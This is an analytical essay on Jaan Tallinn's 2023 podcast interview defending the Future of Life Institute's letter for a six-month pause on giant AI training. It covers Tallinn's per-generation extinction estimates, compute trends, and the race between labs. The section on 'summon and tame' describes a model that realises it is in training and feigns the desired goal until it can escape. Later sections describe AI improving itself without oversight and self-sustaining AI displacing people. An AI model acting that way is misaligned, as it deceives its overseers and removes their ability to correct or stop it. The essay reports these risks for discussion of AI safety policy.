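# Jaan Tallinn's 2023 interview on pausing giant AI experiments

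## The interview and the open letter it discusses

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped to build the calling service Skype and has since spent much of his time and money on the danger that advanced artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity. In March 2023 he signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation he co-founded that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was a language model that the American company OpenAI had released earlier that month. Three weeks after the letter's date, Tallinn defended it in a long interview with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. Much of the interview concerns why Tallinn thought each larger model put everyone's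 life at risk, and why he doubted that the companies training such models would stop voluntarily.

Labenz and Tallinn appear to have spoken on 12 April 2023. Labenz never states the date, but about half an hour into the transcript on The Cognitive Revolution's site he says they are four weeks and one day into the GPT-4 era, and OpenAI released the model on 14 March. The episode came out on 13 April as *Pausing the AI Revolution?* (2023). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the same conversation on its own podcast on 6 July as *Special* (2023), with most of the chapter marks about a minute earlier. Labenz asks all the questions. *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), FLI's newsletter of 31 March, names Gus Docker as the host of FLI's podcast, but he does not take part in this conversation.

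(A warning for anyone who goes to the transcript: speech-recognition software produced it and mangled the names. At the point where Labenz turns to the letter, the printed words are "So let's talk about METR", which is the name of an organisation that tests AI models. He almost certainly said "the letter". The research company Ought appears as "OTT".)

Labenz was a well-informed and friendly interviewer. He used language models at Waymark, a company that makes marketing videos for small businesses, and about six months earlier he had tried an early version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had done its safety work on it. When Tallinn said that, given what he knew at the time, he could not reasonably have put the chance of GPT-4 destroying everything below 1 percent, Labenz replied that he couldn't really argue with that. Labenz raised objections to the letter, but mostly as things other people were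 saying, so Tallinn seldom had to defend a point against someone who rejected it.

According to London Futurists' notes to another interview with him about the pause, Tallinn led much of the engineering of Kazaa, a file-sharing program, and then of Skype in the 1990s and 2000s. Around 2009 he began to read Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who argues that a machine much smarter than people would probably kill them, and went to meet him. He helped to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. He was worried about AI long before GPT-4. In FLI's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he agreed that the time humanity has left is better measured in computing cycles than in years, and reported with concern that the people training large models saw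 no diminishing returns yet.

Tallinn had long been an investor in the AI industry himself. He put money into DeepMind, the London lab, before Google bought it, and in 2021 he led the first funding round of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with an emphasis on safety. He invested partly to have a say in companies that might take on too much risk. When Labenz asked about a leaked Anthropic fundraising document, Tallinn said he could not comment on its accuracy because he was an investor in the company and an observer on its board. His stake later became enormously valuable. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire") is about him. A pause appeared to go against his financial interest, since it would have halted the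 work on which Anthropic's value depended, though a cynic could argue that a company slightly behind the leader benefits when the leader has to stop.

### GPT-4, pretraining and the small number of companies

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its abilities lie in its weights, a vast set of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training, rather than in rules that people write by hand.

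The first stage is pretraining. The computers feed the model a vast amount of text, have it predict each next fragment, compare the prediction with the actual text, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. To predict text well, the model has to pick up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but its developers do not choose which abilities appear or in what order. Tallinn described the stage as "largely an uncontrolled, unsupervised process". Later stages shape how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, for instance, developers reward it for answers they like. In 2023 pretraining was by far the most expensive part. Running a finished model costs very little by comparison, so, as Tallinn pointed out, a company that has paid for the training can afford to run a great many copies at once.

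GPT-4 became the threshold because of how much it could do. Labenz mentioned that it scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, and said that until a month earlier the public had no AI product with a plausible chance of giving good legal or medical advice. But he also said that people who compared answers from GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, side by side preferred GPT-4's only about 70 percent of the time. He found that hard to reconcile with his own impression of the two models.

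"More powerful than GPT-4" is still a difficult limit to enforce. As Akhil complained, OpenAI had broken with custom by withholding the details of how it built the model, so outsiders did not know what they were supposed to stay below. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), its answers to critics and journalists, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) suggested using training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model. Most researchers regarded this as a good proxy for a model's power. A pause could then cover every training run above some threshold.

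A fixed threshold on training calculations is attractive because one can count calculations before a model exists, whereas the model's abilities show only afterwards. The weakness is that the level of ability a given number of calculations can produce keeps changing. Labenz brought up a recent result in which researchers enlarged a model step by step during training and saved around half of the calculations. A saving like that lets a developer train a stronger model without exceeding the threshold.

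Compute is also why FLI could hope to achieve something with a letter. Tallinn thought it lucky that pretraining a large language model takes so much computing power, because only a handful of organisations can pay for it. He put three in the first tier: OpenAI, Anthropic, and DeepMind together with its owner Google. The work is also hard to hide. He said, half joking, that the planet was "breeding alien minds in a way that aliens can see", since the data centres' energy use might be visible from space.

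Tallinn compared AI with nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes huge amounts of energy and a conspicuous plant, so governments can watch for it, but once the material exists, its spread is much harder to control. Pretraining corresponds to enrichment, and the finished weights are only a file. Akhil gave a recent example in FLI's own newsletter, noting that Meta's model LLaMA had leaked onto a file-sharing network within days of its release. The time to intervene was therefore before or during pretraining, which in the spring of 2023 meant persuading or compelling very few companies.

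### What FLI asked for

The letter fills less than two pages. FLI first charged that the labs were locked in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. It then asked four questions. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? FLI argued that unelected tech leaders should not make these decisions.

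The letter covers a wider set of worries than Tallinn's own. In the interview he spends most of his time on extinction and says comparatively little about jobs, and propaganda hardly comes up. Labenz called the letter "a big tent committee sort of document", which seems fair, and its breadth is one reason people with quite different fears could sign it.

In the open letter, FLI called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", so that outsiders could check it, and to include all key actors, since a lab that stops alone mostly loses its place to a competitor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. FLI did not specify which governments, how soon the labs had to act, or how the pause would be checked.

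During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write a shared set of safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, and outside experts were to audit and oversee their use. A system that met the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts apply this severe standard before they convict, and FLI does little to justify it. In a footnote it claims ample legal precedent, but its example is the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A product can fall well short of safety beyond reasonable doubt and still pose no unreasonable risk. The choice between the two standards would have determined whether a pause could end after six months or only after many years.

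FLI also wanted developers to work with policymakers on a programme of regulation, and the minimum it set was long:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other marks of origin, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
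- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

FLI conceded in its FAQs that building all this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but said it hoped a pause would channel political will towards the work. It set out its recommendations in a companion paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*, dated 12 April 2023, the day Tallinn and Labenz spoke.

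FLI described the pause as a step back from the race to ever-larger unpredictable models, not a halt to AI development in general. It wanted researchers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. Systems already on the market could stay there, and FLI promised a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy their benefits and have time to adapt. Labenz took the letter to permit small models and the fine-tuning of existing ones (further training for a particular use), which fits the text, although FLI did not say so explicitly.

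The letter's title is part of its argument. A year later, Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, explained in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the letter referred to giant AI experiments because the engineers who train a new generation of AI do not know what capabilities or risks it will have. As precedents, FLI listed other kinds of work on which society had "hit pause", including human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

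### How FLI wrote the letter, and who signed it

Tallinn traced the letter to a catch-up call at FLI on 21 March 2023. By then it was respectable to be alarmed about AI. The columnist Ezra Klein had written in the New York Times about the labs racing to summon minds, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had published a warning about language models around the same time. People inside the labs had privately told FLI of similar fears. Tallinn thought people still lacked common knowledge in the game theorist's sense, where each person is worried, knows that the others are worried, and knows that they know it too. An open letter can create common knowledge that no number of private conversations could.

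Tallinn also told Labenz that the labs' leaders had said many sensible things about the need to be careful and perhaps one day to slow down, but had never said when. OpenAI had written in a recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the compute used for new models. FLI quoted this passage in the letter and answered, "We agree. That point is now."

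Tallinn admitted that the letter would have been much better if the drafters had taken several weeks, but they preferred to put out something that felt okay. They included the six-month figure in some drafts and removed it from others before deciding to keep it. According to FLI's FAQs, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI-focused non-profit organisations and with outside experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. The other signatories did not help write the letter and learned of it when FLI asked them to sign.

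The founders differed on what they expected from the letter. Max Tegmark, the physicist who is FLI's president and helped lead the effort, told the news site Semafor that September that he had never expected an immediate pause. He mainly wanted to let people ask whether to slow down without fear of looking like Luddites (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). Tallinn was more hopeful in April, when he called an actual pause "very much open" and gave double-digit odds both for and against it. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre reported that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up.

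The letter is dated 22 March, one day after the call, but the press did not cover it until a week later. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) appeared in Fortune on the morning of 29 March. FLI probably spent the days between gathering its first names under embargo. Somebody broke the embargo by sharing the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added people who had never signed. Two days after Kahn's report, FLI said that it had improved its checks and that all the names at the top of the list were now genuine.

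That episode makes the early totals unreliable. Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and Akhil more than 30,000 on 31 March, but the Future of Life Institute showed only 27,565 on a copy of the letter that it made on 5 May. Signatures do not normally go down, and the likeliest explanation is that FLI was weeding out or holding back names it had not verified. In 2026 the count on the letter's page stood at 31,810. The response astonished Tallinn, who remembered earlier FLI letters as drawing a thousand signatures or fewer. (He cannot have been counting the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of guidelines from 2017 for which FLI claimed more than 5,000.)

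Bengio and Russell headed the list of prominent signatories, followed closely by Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Harari. Emad Mostaque signed as chief executive of Stability AI, which Labenz thought was close to the leading labs. Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a safety-minded start-up in which Tallinn had invested, also signed. So did three research scientists at DeepMind, including Victoria Krakovna, another co-founder of FLI. The list does not include the head of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

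## Tallinn's argument that each larger model risks human extinction

Tallinn starts from the fact that humans, not chimpanzees, decide what happens on the planet. He thinks this is because humans are the most capable species, and that they are now working hard to give up that position. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?* he told Labenz that we may be seeing the last years of a 100,000-year period in which humans were in charge. It might even be the end of four billion years of evolution, which he isn't sure would continue after AI had taken apart and rebuilt the solar system.

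The comparison is alarming only if AI surpasses human ability. Tallinn complained about a story he finds widespread in Asia, in which AI gets smarter until it becomes conscious, and is then just like us and has to be given the vote. He thinks AI will probably be very competent without being conscious, and that competence is all it needs to take control of the future. In 2023 he said progress might level off until researchers found new methods, but thought it probably would not. It has not levelled off, and AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

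Still, the chimpanzee comparison shows only that a gap in ability can be enough to lose control, not how large the gap has to be. Chimpanzees also had no part in making humans, whereas people train AI systems and can test them, alter them or decline to release them. Tallinn next argues that these options help less than one would hope.

### Summon and tame

In the 1980s, programmers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and coding the rules they used to make decisions. Anyone could read those rules. Supervised learning came later. In this method, people label examples, such as pictures of 3s and 7s, and the machine learns to tell them apart without being given rules. Pretraining a language model doesn't require those labels either, and the model learns whatever skills help it predict text.

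Tallinn calls this last approach "summon and tame". A company spends hundreds of millions of dollars summoning a mind it does not control, looks at the result, and tries to tame it. He thinks this works while the mind is not very powerful, but "might not work for very long".

Labenz gave an example of how little developers can foresee about a new model's abilities. In one test, a model has to judge whether someone who lost a bet at favourable odds was sensible to take it. Larger models had tended to do worse, with GPT-3.5 scoring below GPT-3, because the outcome influenced their answers. GPT-4 then got essentially all of the questions right. A model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly as developers scale it up, so they probably couldn't have predicted the jump from the error curve they watch during training. This ability is harmless, but Labenz worried that a dangerous one could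 arrive in the same way.

When taming a model, developers can select for its behaviour but not for its motives, and many different sets of motives would lead to the same good answers. Training therefore amounts, in Tallinn's words, to "picking essentially random minds out from behavioral classes". He is most afraid of a model that realises it is in training and pretends to have the goal its developers are looking for, so that they keep it, until it can escape.

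Labenz brought up Yudkowsky's comparison with human evolution, and Tallinn made it more precise. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced successfully, but it didn't give them an understanding of that aim. It gave them heuristics that worked well for reproduction in the ancestral environment but work much less well now. People learned only recently what selection had favoured, and Labenz remarked that the discovery has had little effect on what anyone does all day. Similarly, AI systems selected for their behaviour could do what we want in training for reasons that stop producing what we want once their circumstances change.

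This is good evidence that selection can go wrong, but not of how often it will. AI developers can, to a limited extent, examine a model's motives and start again if they look bad, which natural selection cannot do with animals. Whether they can do this well enough is an empirical question, and Tallinn was pessimistic about it in 2023. When Labenz asked whether he saw a promising way to stop models from exploiting their evaluators' weaknesses, he said no, though he called it very much an open research question.

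### The estimate for each generation

Labenz then asked for the odds of a serious catastrophe over the next two, five or ten years. Tallinn gave them per generation, meaning each tenfold increase in the compute used in the largest training runs. He put the risk of a "life ending disaster" at 1 to 50 percent per generation, with a new generation every 6 to 18 months. For a single figure he took the geometric mean of 1 and 50, about 7 percent. Compute will run out eventually, but he thought five or six more generations were probably possible, and "at that point, we are more likely dead than not".

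That last step does not follow from the 7 percent figure. If each generation has the same independent risk *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* generations ends in disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Risk per generation | Total after five | Total after six |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 7% | 30% | 35% |
| 11% | 44% | 50% |
| 12.5% | 49% | 55% |
| 50% | 97% | 98% |

At 7 percent it takes ten generations to pass even odds. To get there in six, each would have to carry about 11 percent.

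A different reading of the range could rescue the conclusion. The geometric mean is a reasonable midpoint for a range this wide, but it is not the average risk. Tallinn names no distribution, but if the range is log-uniform, the true figure is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 percent as between 20 and 40. The average is then 12.5 percent, and six generations with independent risks give a 55 percent chance of disaster. The risks are probably not independent, though, since whatever makes one generation dangerous is likely to make the next one dangerous too. If a single unknown rate applies to all six generations, the total drops to 43 percent.

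Tallinn's account of summon and tame suggests that the risk rises as models get stronger. If it began at 1 percent and doubled with every generation, the cumulative risk would reach 51 percent after six generations. So Tallinn may be right that we would more likely be dead than not, but he needs an assumption he didn't state. I suspect the 7 percent was never his view. About nineteen minutes earlier, he had told Labenz that if the world cannot constrain these experiments "then we're just going to die", and called this a fairly confident prediction.

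A risk of 1 to 50 percent per generation compounds over six generations to a 6 to 98 percent chance of extinction, a range that covers most views of the danger from AI. Nobody can narrow it by counting past cases. The range doesn't support a forecast that we will probably die, but it does support caution, because even 6 percent is an extraordinary risk to run with everyone's life.

Other people's estimates tend to be towards the lower end. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A risk of exactly 10 percent, spread over six generations, would be a little under 2 percent for each. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10 percent "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic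 researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Labenz pressed Tallinn on whether humanity had just survived a 7 percent risk with GPT-4. Tallinn really wanted to say no, but admitted that hindsight had anchored him. He retreated to 1 percent, the bottom of his 1 to 50 percent range, which is a much weaker but more defensible claim, and one Labenz couldn't really argue with. Humanity's survival counts against the 50 percent end of the range, but it doesn't settle whether the risk was 7 percent, since humanity would survive a risk of that size 93 times out of 100.

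### Training compute since GPT-4

Tallinn defined a generation by compute, which makes it possible to estimate roughly how many have passed. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, but outside researchers usually put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations). Nearly 45 months passed between GPT-4's release and early December 2026. In that time, the largest training runs would have grown about 300-fold at Tallinn's slowest pace and more than ten-million-fold at his fastest.

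They seem to have grown much less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used under 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心 on Anthropic's disclosures, says these included models that pushed the frontier of capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. So most of these models used no more than five times as much compute as GPT-4, which is less than one of Tallinn's generations.

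"Most" allows for some larger runs. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov used a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and guessed 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a bigger run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. The first would be a little over one generation and the second a little under two. These are an informed outsider's guesses, but even the larger is about 75 times GPT-4's compute, well short of 300 times.

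On this count, Tallinn overestimated how fast compute would grow. The lack of a catastrophe is also little evidence for or against his risk estimate, because one or two generations at 7 percent risk each would leave an 86 to 93 percent chance of survival.

A model's generation no longer measures what Tallinn feared. Developers have found ways to get more ability out of the same number of calculations, and much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), compares pretraining loss with an index of ability that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks. Pretraining loss is a model's error at predicting text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on the index, according to the table of Kaplan's figures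 on the Japanese site oaoage.com. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet have nearly the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

These figures show that a model can become much more capable after pretraining ends, although they are based on loss rather than compute and so do not show how many calculations each improvement took. Tallinn had located the danger in pretraining, the "summoning", and treated reinforcement learning as part of the "taming". By 2026 the taming was also making models more capable. That weakens his way of counting generations, but it arguably supports his argument about motives, because reinforcement learning selects directly by behaviour. Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining loss alone might push companies towards the riskier kind of training.

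### AI that develops AI

Tallinn named AI development as the threshold he feared most, though Labenz had expected him to name deception. He described AI as a non-human, automated decision-maker, and said every leader knows that delegating a decision means giving up some control over the result. In his view, there may be many decisions people should keep for themselves, but developing AI is the one they are already rushing to hand over. He argued that once language models can do it better than any human researcher, the most capable systems will appear without human help and possibly without anyone asking a human, which would put humanity in danger.

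He distinguished this from using one AI system to constrain another, which Anthropic was already doing with a method it calls constitutional AI. He also considered it lucky that current AI runs slowly and is hard to train in secret. He thought crossing the threshold could change that, because language models might design systems that are not language models.

The best evidence on how close this is comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models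 About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. METR says much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

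Tallinn was talking about AI that develops AI better than any human can. A doubling of speed, even taken at face value, falls short of that because human researchers are still doing some of the work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

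Tallinn's warning about a feedback loop, in which AI helps build better AI, is the part of his 2023 argument that has held up best. He described the loop when language models were barely useful to AI researchers, and AI companies now describe it themselves. AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves, as Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that keeps improving AI with nobody in control.

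### Are the odds fixed?

Amodei rejects the kind of reasoning behind a per-generation estimate, though he does not mention Tallinn. He recalls people who imagined building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, the probability depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect its internal workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but agrees that the industry should slow down.

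Amodei is right that a constant 7 percent leaves out anything developers might learn between one generation and the next. But Tallinn does not really believe the odds are fixed either. He told Labenz that humanity was living a lottery ticket whose odds it could partly improve. The two men disagree about how much a careful developer can improve those odds. Tallinn found much more of a safety culture at Anthropic than at DeepMind, but considered the difference secondary to the risk that every new model imposed on everyone. Amodei considers such differences most of what matters and the reason Anthropic exists.

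I don't think either Tallinn or Amodei has the evidence to settle this. It depends on whether developers can recognise bad motives before a model is capable enough to hide them. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, but he doesn't offer a measurement to support that. He and Tallinn agree more about AI that develops AI. One of the five principles Amodei proposes for legislation is a set of speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

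### Tallinn's interviews in 2026

In Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, a late April 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Tallinn talked less about training runs and more about the economy. His main fear was now "self-sustaining AI", which can build its own infrastructure and improve itself without people. He asked Hsu to imagine an AI company that automates one job after another, fires its staff, finally replaces the chief executive, and goes on developing AI exactly as before with no humans in it. Meanwhile, the wider economy turns towards serving AI, data centres outbid farms for land, and people may starve because the economy serves them less and less.

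Tallinn thought the detailed version of this story was improbable, because it has too many steps, but easy to understand. It is also a reply to people who say we can always pull the plug. He said we sort of pulled the plug on COVID, and it is still going. The story is easier to believe than a sudden disaster at the next tenfold increase, because it doesn't require any single training run to be fatal. But it also makes the risk from each generation of models harder to quantify.

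Tallinn avoided giving Manifold an overall probability of doom because he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. He did say that if he gave up working on AI risk and spent his time dancing, we would be "like 80, 80% doomed or something". An 80 percent risk over six generations works out to about 24 percent for each, more than three times his midpoint in 2023, though he was answering a different question. On timing, he expected "years, not decades", and stressed that he was not 90 percent sure of any of it.

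By December he was speaking more starkly. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Laura Kuenssberg of the BBC he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control. Two other accounts of the interview, Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026), are milder and describe extinction as something that could happen. All three accounts make extinction conditional on a failure to control AI.

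In 2023, Tallinn asked companies not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4, because nobody knew what the next tenfold increase in compute would produce. In December 2026, he asked for a moratorium on further training, during which people could keep using existing models. His reason then was that AI was helping to build more AI, a process he told the BBC "needs to stop."

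## The race between AI companies and the reasons for asking for six months

In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, Tallinn told Labenz that the world was lucky in the people who ran the big labs, because they at least did not dismiss the risks. He praised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for being so explicit about them. Tallinn did not blame the race on reckless leaders, but he doubted that their awareness of the risks did much to restrain the companies, which have incentives of their own and are hard even for their leaders to control.

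In April 2023 Tallinn expected more labs to join the three in his first tier. Labenz asked how many organisations could carry out a GPT-5-type project in five years if chips kept improving during a pause. Tallinn wouldn't look that far ahead. He guessed "probably a dozen" in two years, a number he said he was pulling out of thin air, then settled on between 10 and 100, nearer to 10. Labenz suggested Meta, Microsoft, Apple and perhaps Tesla, and Tallinn added that by then people should also watch Europe and China.

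Tallinn's guess was about right if models of roughly GPT-4's scale count as GPT-5-type projects. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 12 developers with models above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, which is about that scale. The two men were discussing the next generation, though, and fewer developers had gone that far. But Tallinn was estimating how many could, whether or not they would.

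The leaked Anthropic fundraising document gave Tallinn a more immediate reason to worry. Labenz had not seen it, but he cited press reports that the company wanted to raise about $5 billion, expected its next model to cost $1 billion to train, and predicted that companies that fell behind in 2025 and 2026 might never catch up. Labenz said this did not sound like a company that was about to pause. Tallinn could not confirm any of this, but said that if the document was accurate, it was strong evidence of a massive race between American companies "that is going to get us killed", and he asked for the race to be stopped.

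So far no company seems to have built a lead that the others can't close. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). With leads that short, a company that stopped alone for six months could easily go from first place to last.

### Why a safety-minded company joins the race

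Labenz asked why Anthropic, which emphasizes safety, was training frontier models. Tallinn pointed him to an interview that Dario and Daniela Amodei had given FLI's podcast in early 2022. They argued that some abilities appear only in the most capable models, so researchers who work on weaker ones can learn only so much about how to make AI safe. More capable models are also easier to interact with, which makes them easier to study.

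Tallinn thought this made a lot of sense and called it a genuine dilemma. But safety research on a new model can begin only after somebody has trained it, and in his view each training run carries a risk of killing everyone. The finished weights can also leak. He asked how many more generations Anthropic could safely go through this way, and thought people had not put enough work into the trade-off.

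Labenz noticed that the argument depends heavily on what other companies do. If nobody else were going to train the next model, Anthropic could also refrain, and everyone could study the models they already had. Tallinn agreed that competitive pressure was one plausible explanation for Anthropic's behaviour. He was much more positive about Conjecture, which tried to combine weaker models into a system whose workings people could predict, without training frontier models.

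By 2026 Amodei had a further argument for being at the front, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that the method works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, cites both admissions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices, and that this is a bad trade if the best practices are still far from good enough. It is hard to say which effect is larger, since nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic in it.

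Tallinn faced a version of the same dilemma as an investor. He did not want his money to speed the companies up, so he tried to take stakes just large enough to be heard. To invest in DeepMind, he had to approach its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, at a conference. After he joined its board, other AI companies were easier to invest in. He told founders that he was investing his own money and had no boss, so he could give up profits if that did some good and would take their side if they felt uneasy about, say, a defence contract. Venture capitalists find this harder to promise because they manage other people's money.

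Anthropic is a fair test of this policy. Two years after Tallinn first invested, the company was apparently planning a billion-dollar training run of the kind he feared most. He may have made the company more careful in ways outsiders can't see. But he did not keep it out of the race, and by April 2023 he was publicly asking for a pause.

### Why six months

Tallinn wanted the letter to turn private worry into common knowledge, and to set a date for labs that talked of slowing down "at some point". His third aim determined the length of the pause. People kept asking what six months could achieve, and he answered that it would create "confidence that we can pause". If the labs stopped once, they and everyone else would know that they could do it again when it mattered more.

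Tallinn had also thought about what would happen if the labs refused. If a call for an indefinite pause failed, people could say that the labs would of course have stopped for six months, but nobody stops indefinitely. They couldn't use that excuse if a call for six months failed, so if one of the two had to fail, he preferred that it be the six-month call. Labenz added a point he had read in Mowshowitz's newsletter, that anyone who expects to need coordination later should start building it now, even if they can get only a little at first.

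This is a good argument for a short pause, but it works only if a refusal is hard to explain away. The labs could still offer other excuses, such as that FLI had not said exactly what had to stop or that their competitors would not join in.

Tallinn hoped that researchers would use the six months for interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had published a list of 200 open problems, many of which people could work on with older models. Tallinn was also interested in a project at the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, to test what models were capable of. He wanted labs to run such tests throughout training instead of examining only the finished model. A pause would also have given society six more months of living with GPT-4. Tallinn did not offer six months as an estimate of how long it would take to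 make AI safe, and promised only that "we're going to be in a better place".

Labenz asked what would make him comfortable with training GPT-5. Tallinn replied that the big question was how much risk people were willing to take. He said the risk did not have to be zero, since a comet could hit the planet before the call ended. But he named no acceptable level, so he could not say when the labs should resume after the pause FLI had called for.

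In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose tying pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities rather than to a date. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers are told and pause too. The labs can then agree on the conditions before anyone knows whose model will fail.

### When a promise is enough

Whether the labs could have paused simply by promising each other to do so depends on what a lab would gain by breaking its promise. In a simple example, two labs, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for lab A. Lab B's numbers are the same with the roles swapped.

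| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

If A expects B to pause, A does better by pausing too (4 against 3). If A expects B to race, A does better by racing (2 against 0). So the labs can get stuck in a race that neither wants, but once each trusts the other's promise to pause, neither has a reason to break its own.

A does not have to trust B completely to pause. If *p* is the probability that B pauses, A can expect 4*p* from pausing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Pausing is better when *p* is above two thirds. Common knowledge matters because B's decision depends on what B expects A to do. A may know that B is worried and still race if it thinks that B doesn't trust A to stop.

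Trust is also harder to sustain among more labs. Suppose one racing lab is enough to ruin the pause for the rest, and each lab is independently 90 percent likely to keep its word. A lab with two rivals can be 81 percent confident that both will pause, which is enough to justify pausing too. With eleven rivals, as in Tallinn's forecast of a dozen labs, its confidence falls to 31 percent, and it should race.

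If a lab that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, racing is better whether B pauses (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). Both labs then race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise is useless because each lab gains by breaking its word. Somebody has to penalize racing. An expected penalty of just over 1 brings back the first case, where trust is enough, and one of more than 2 makes pausing better whatever the other lab does. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalties have to be twice as large.

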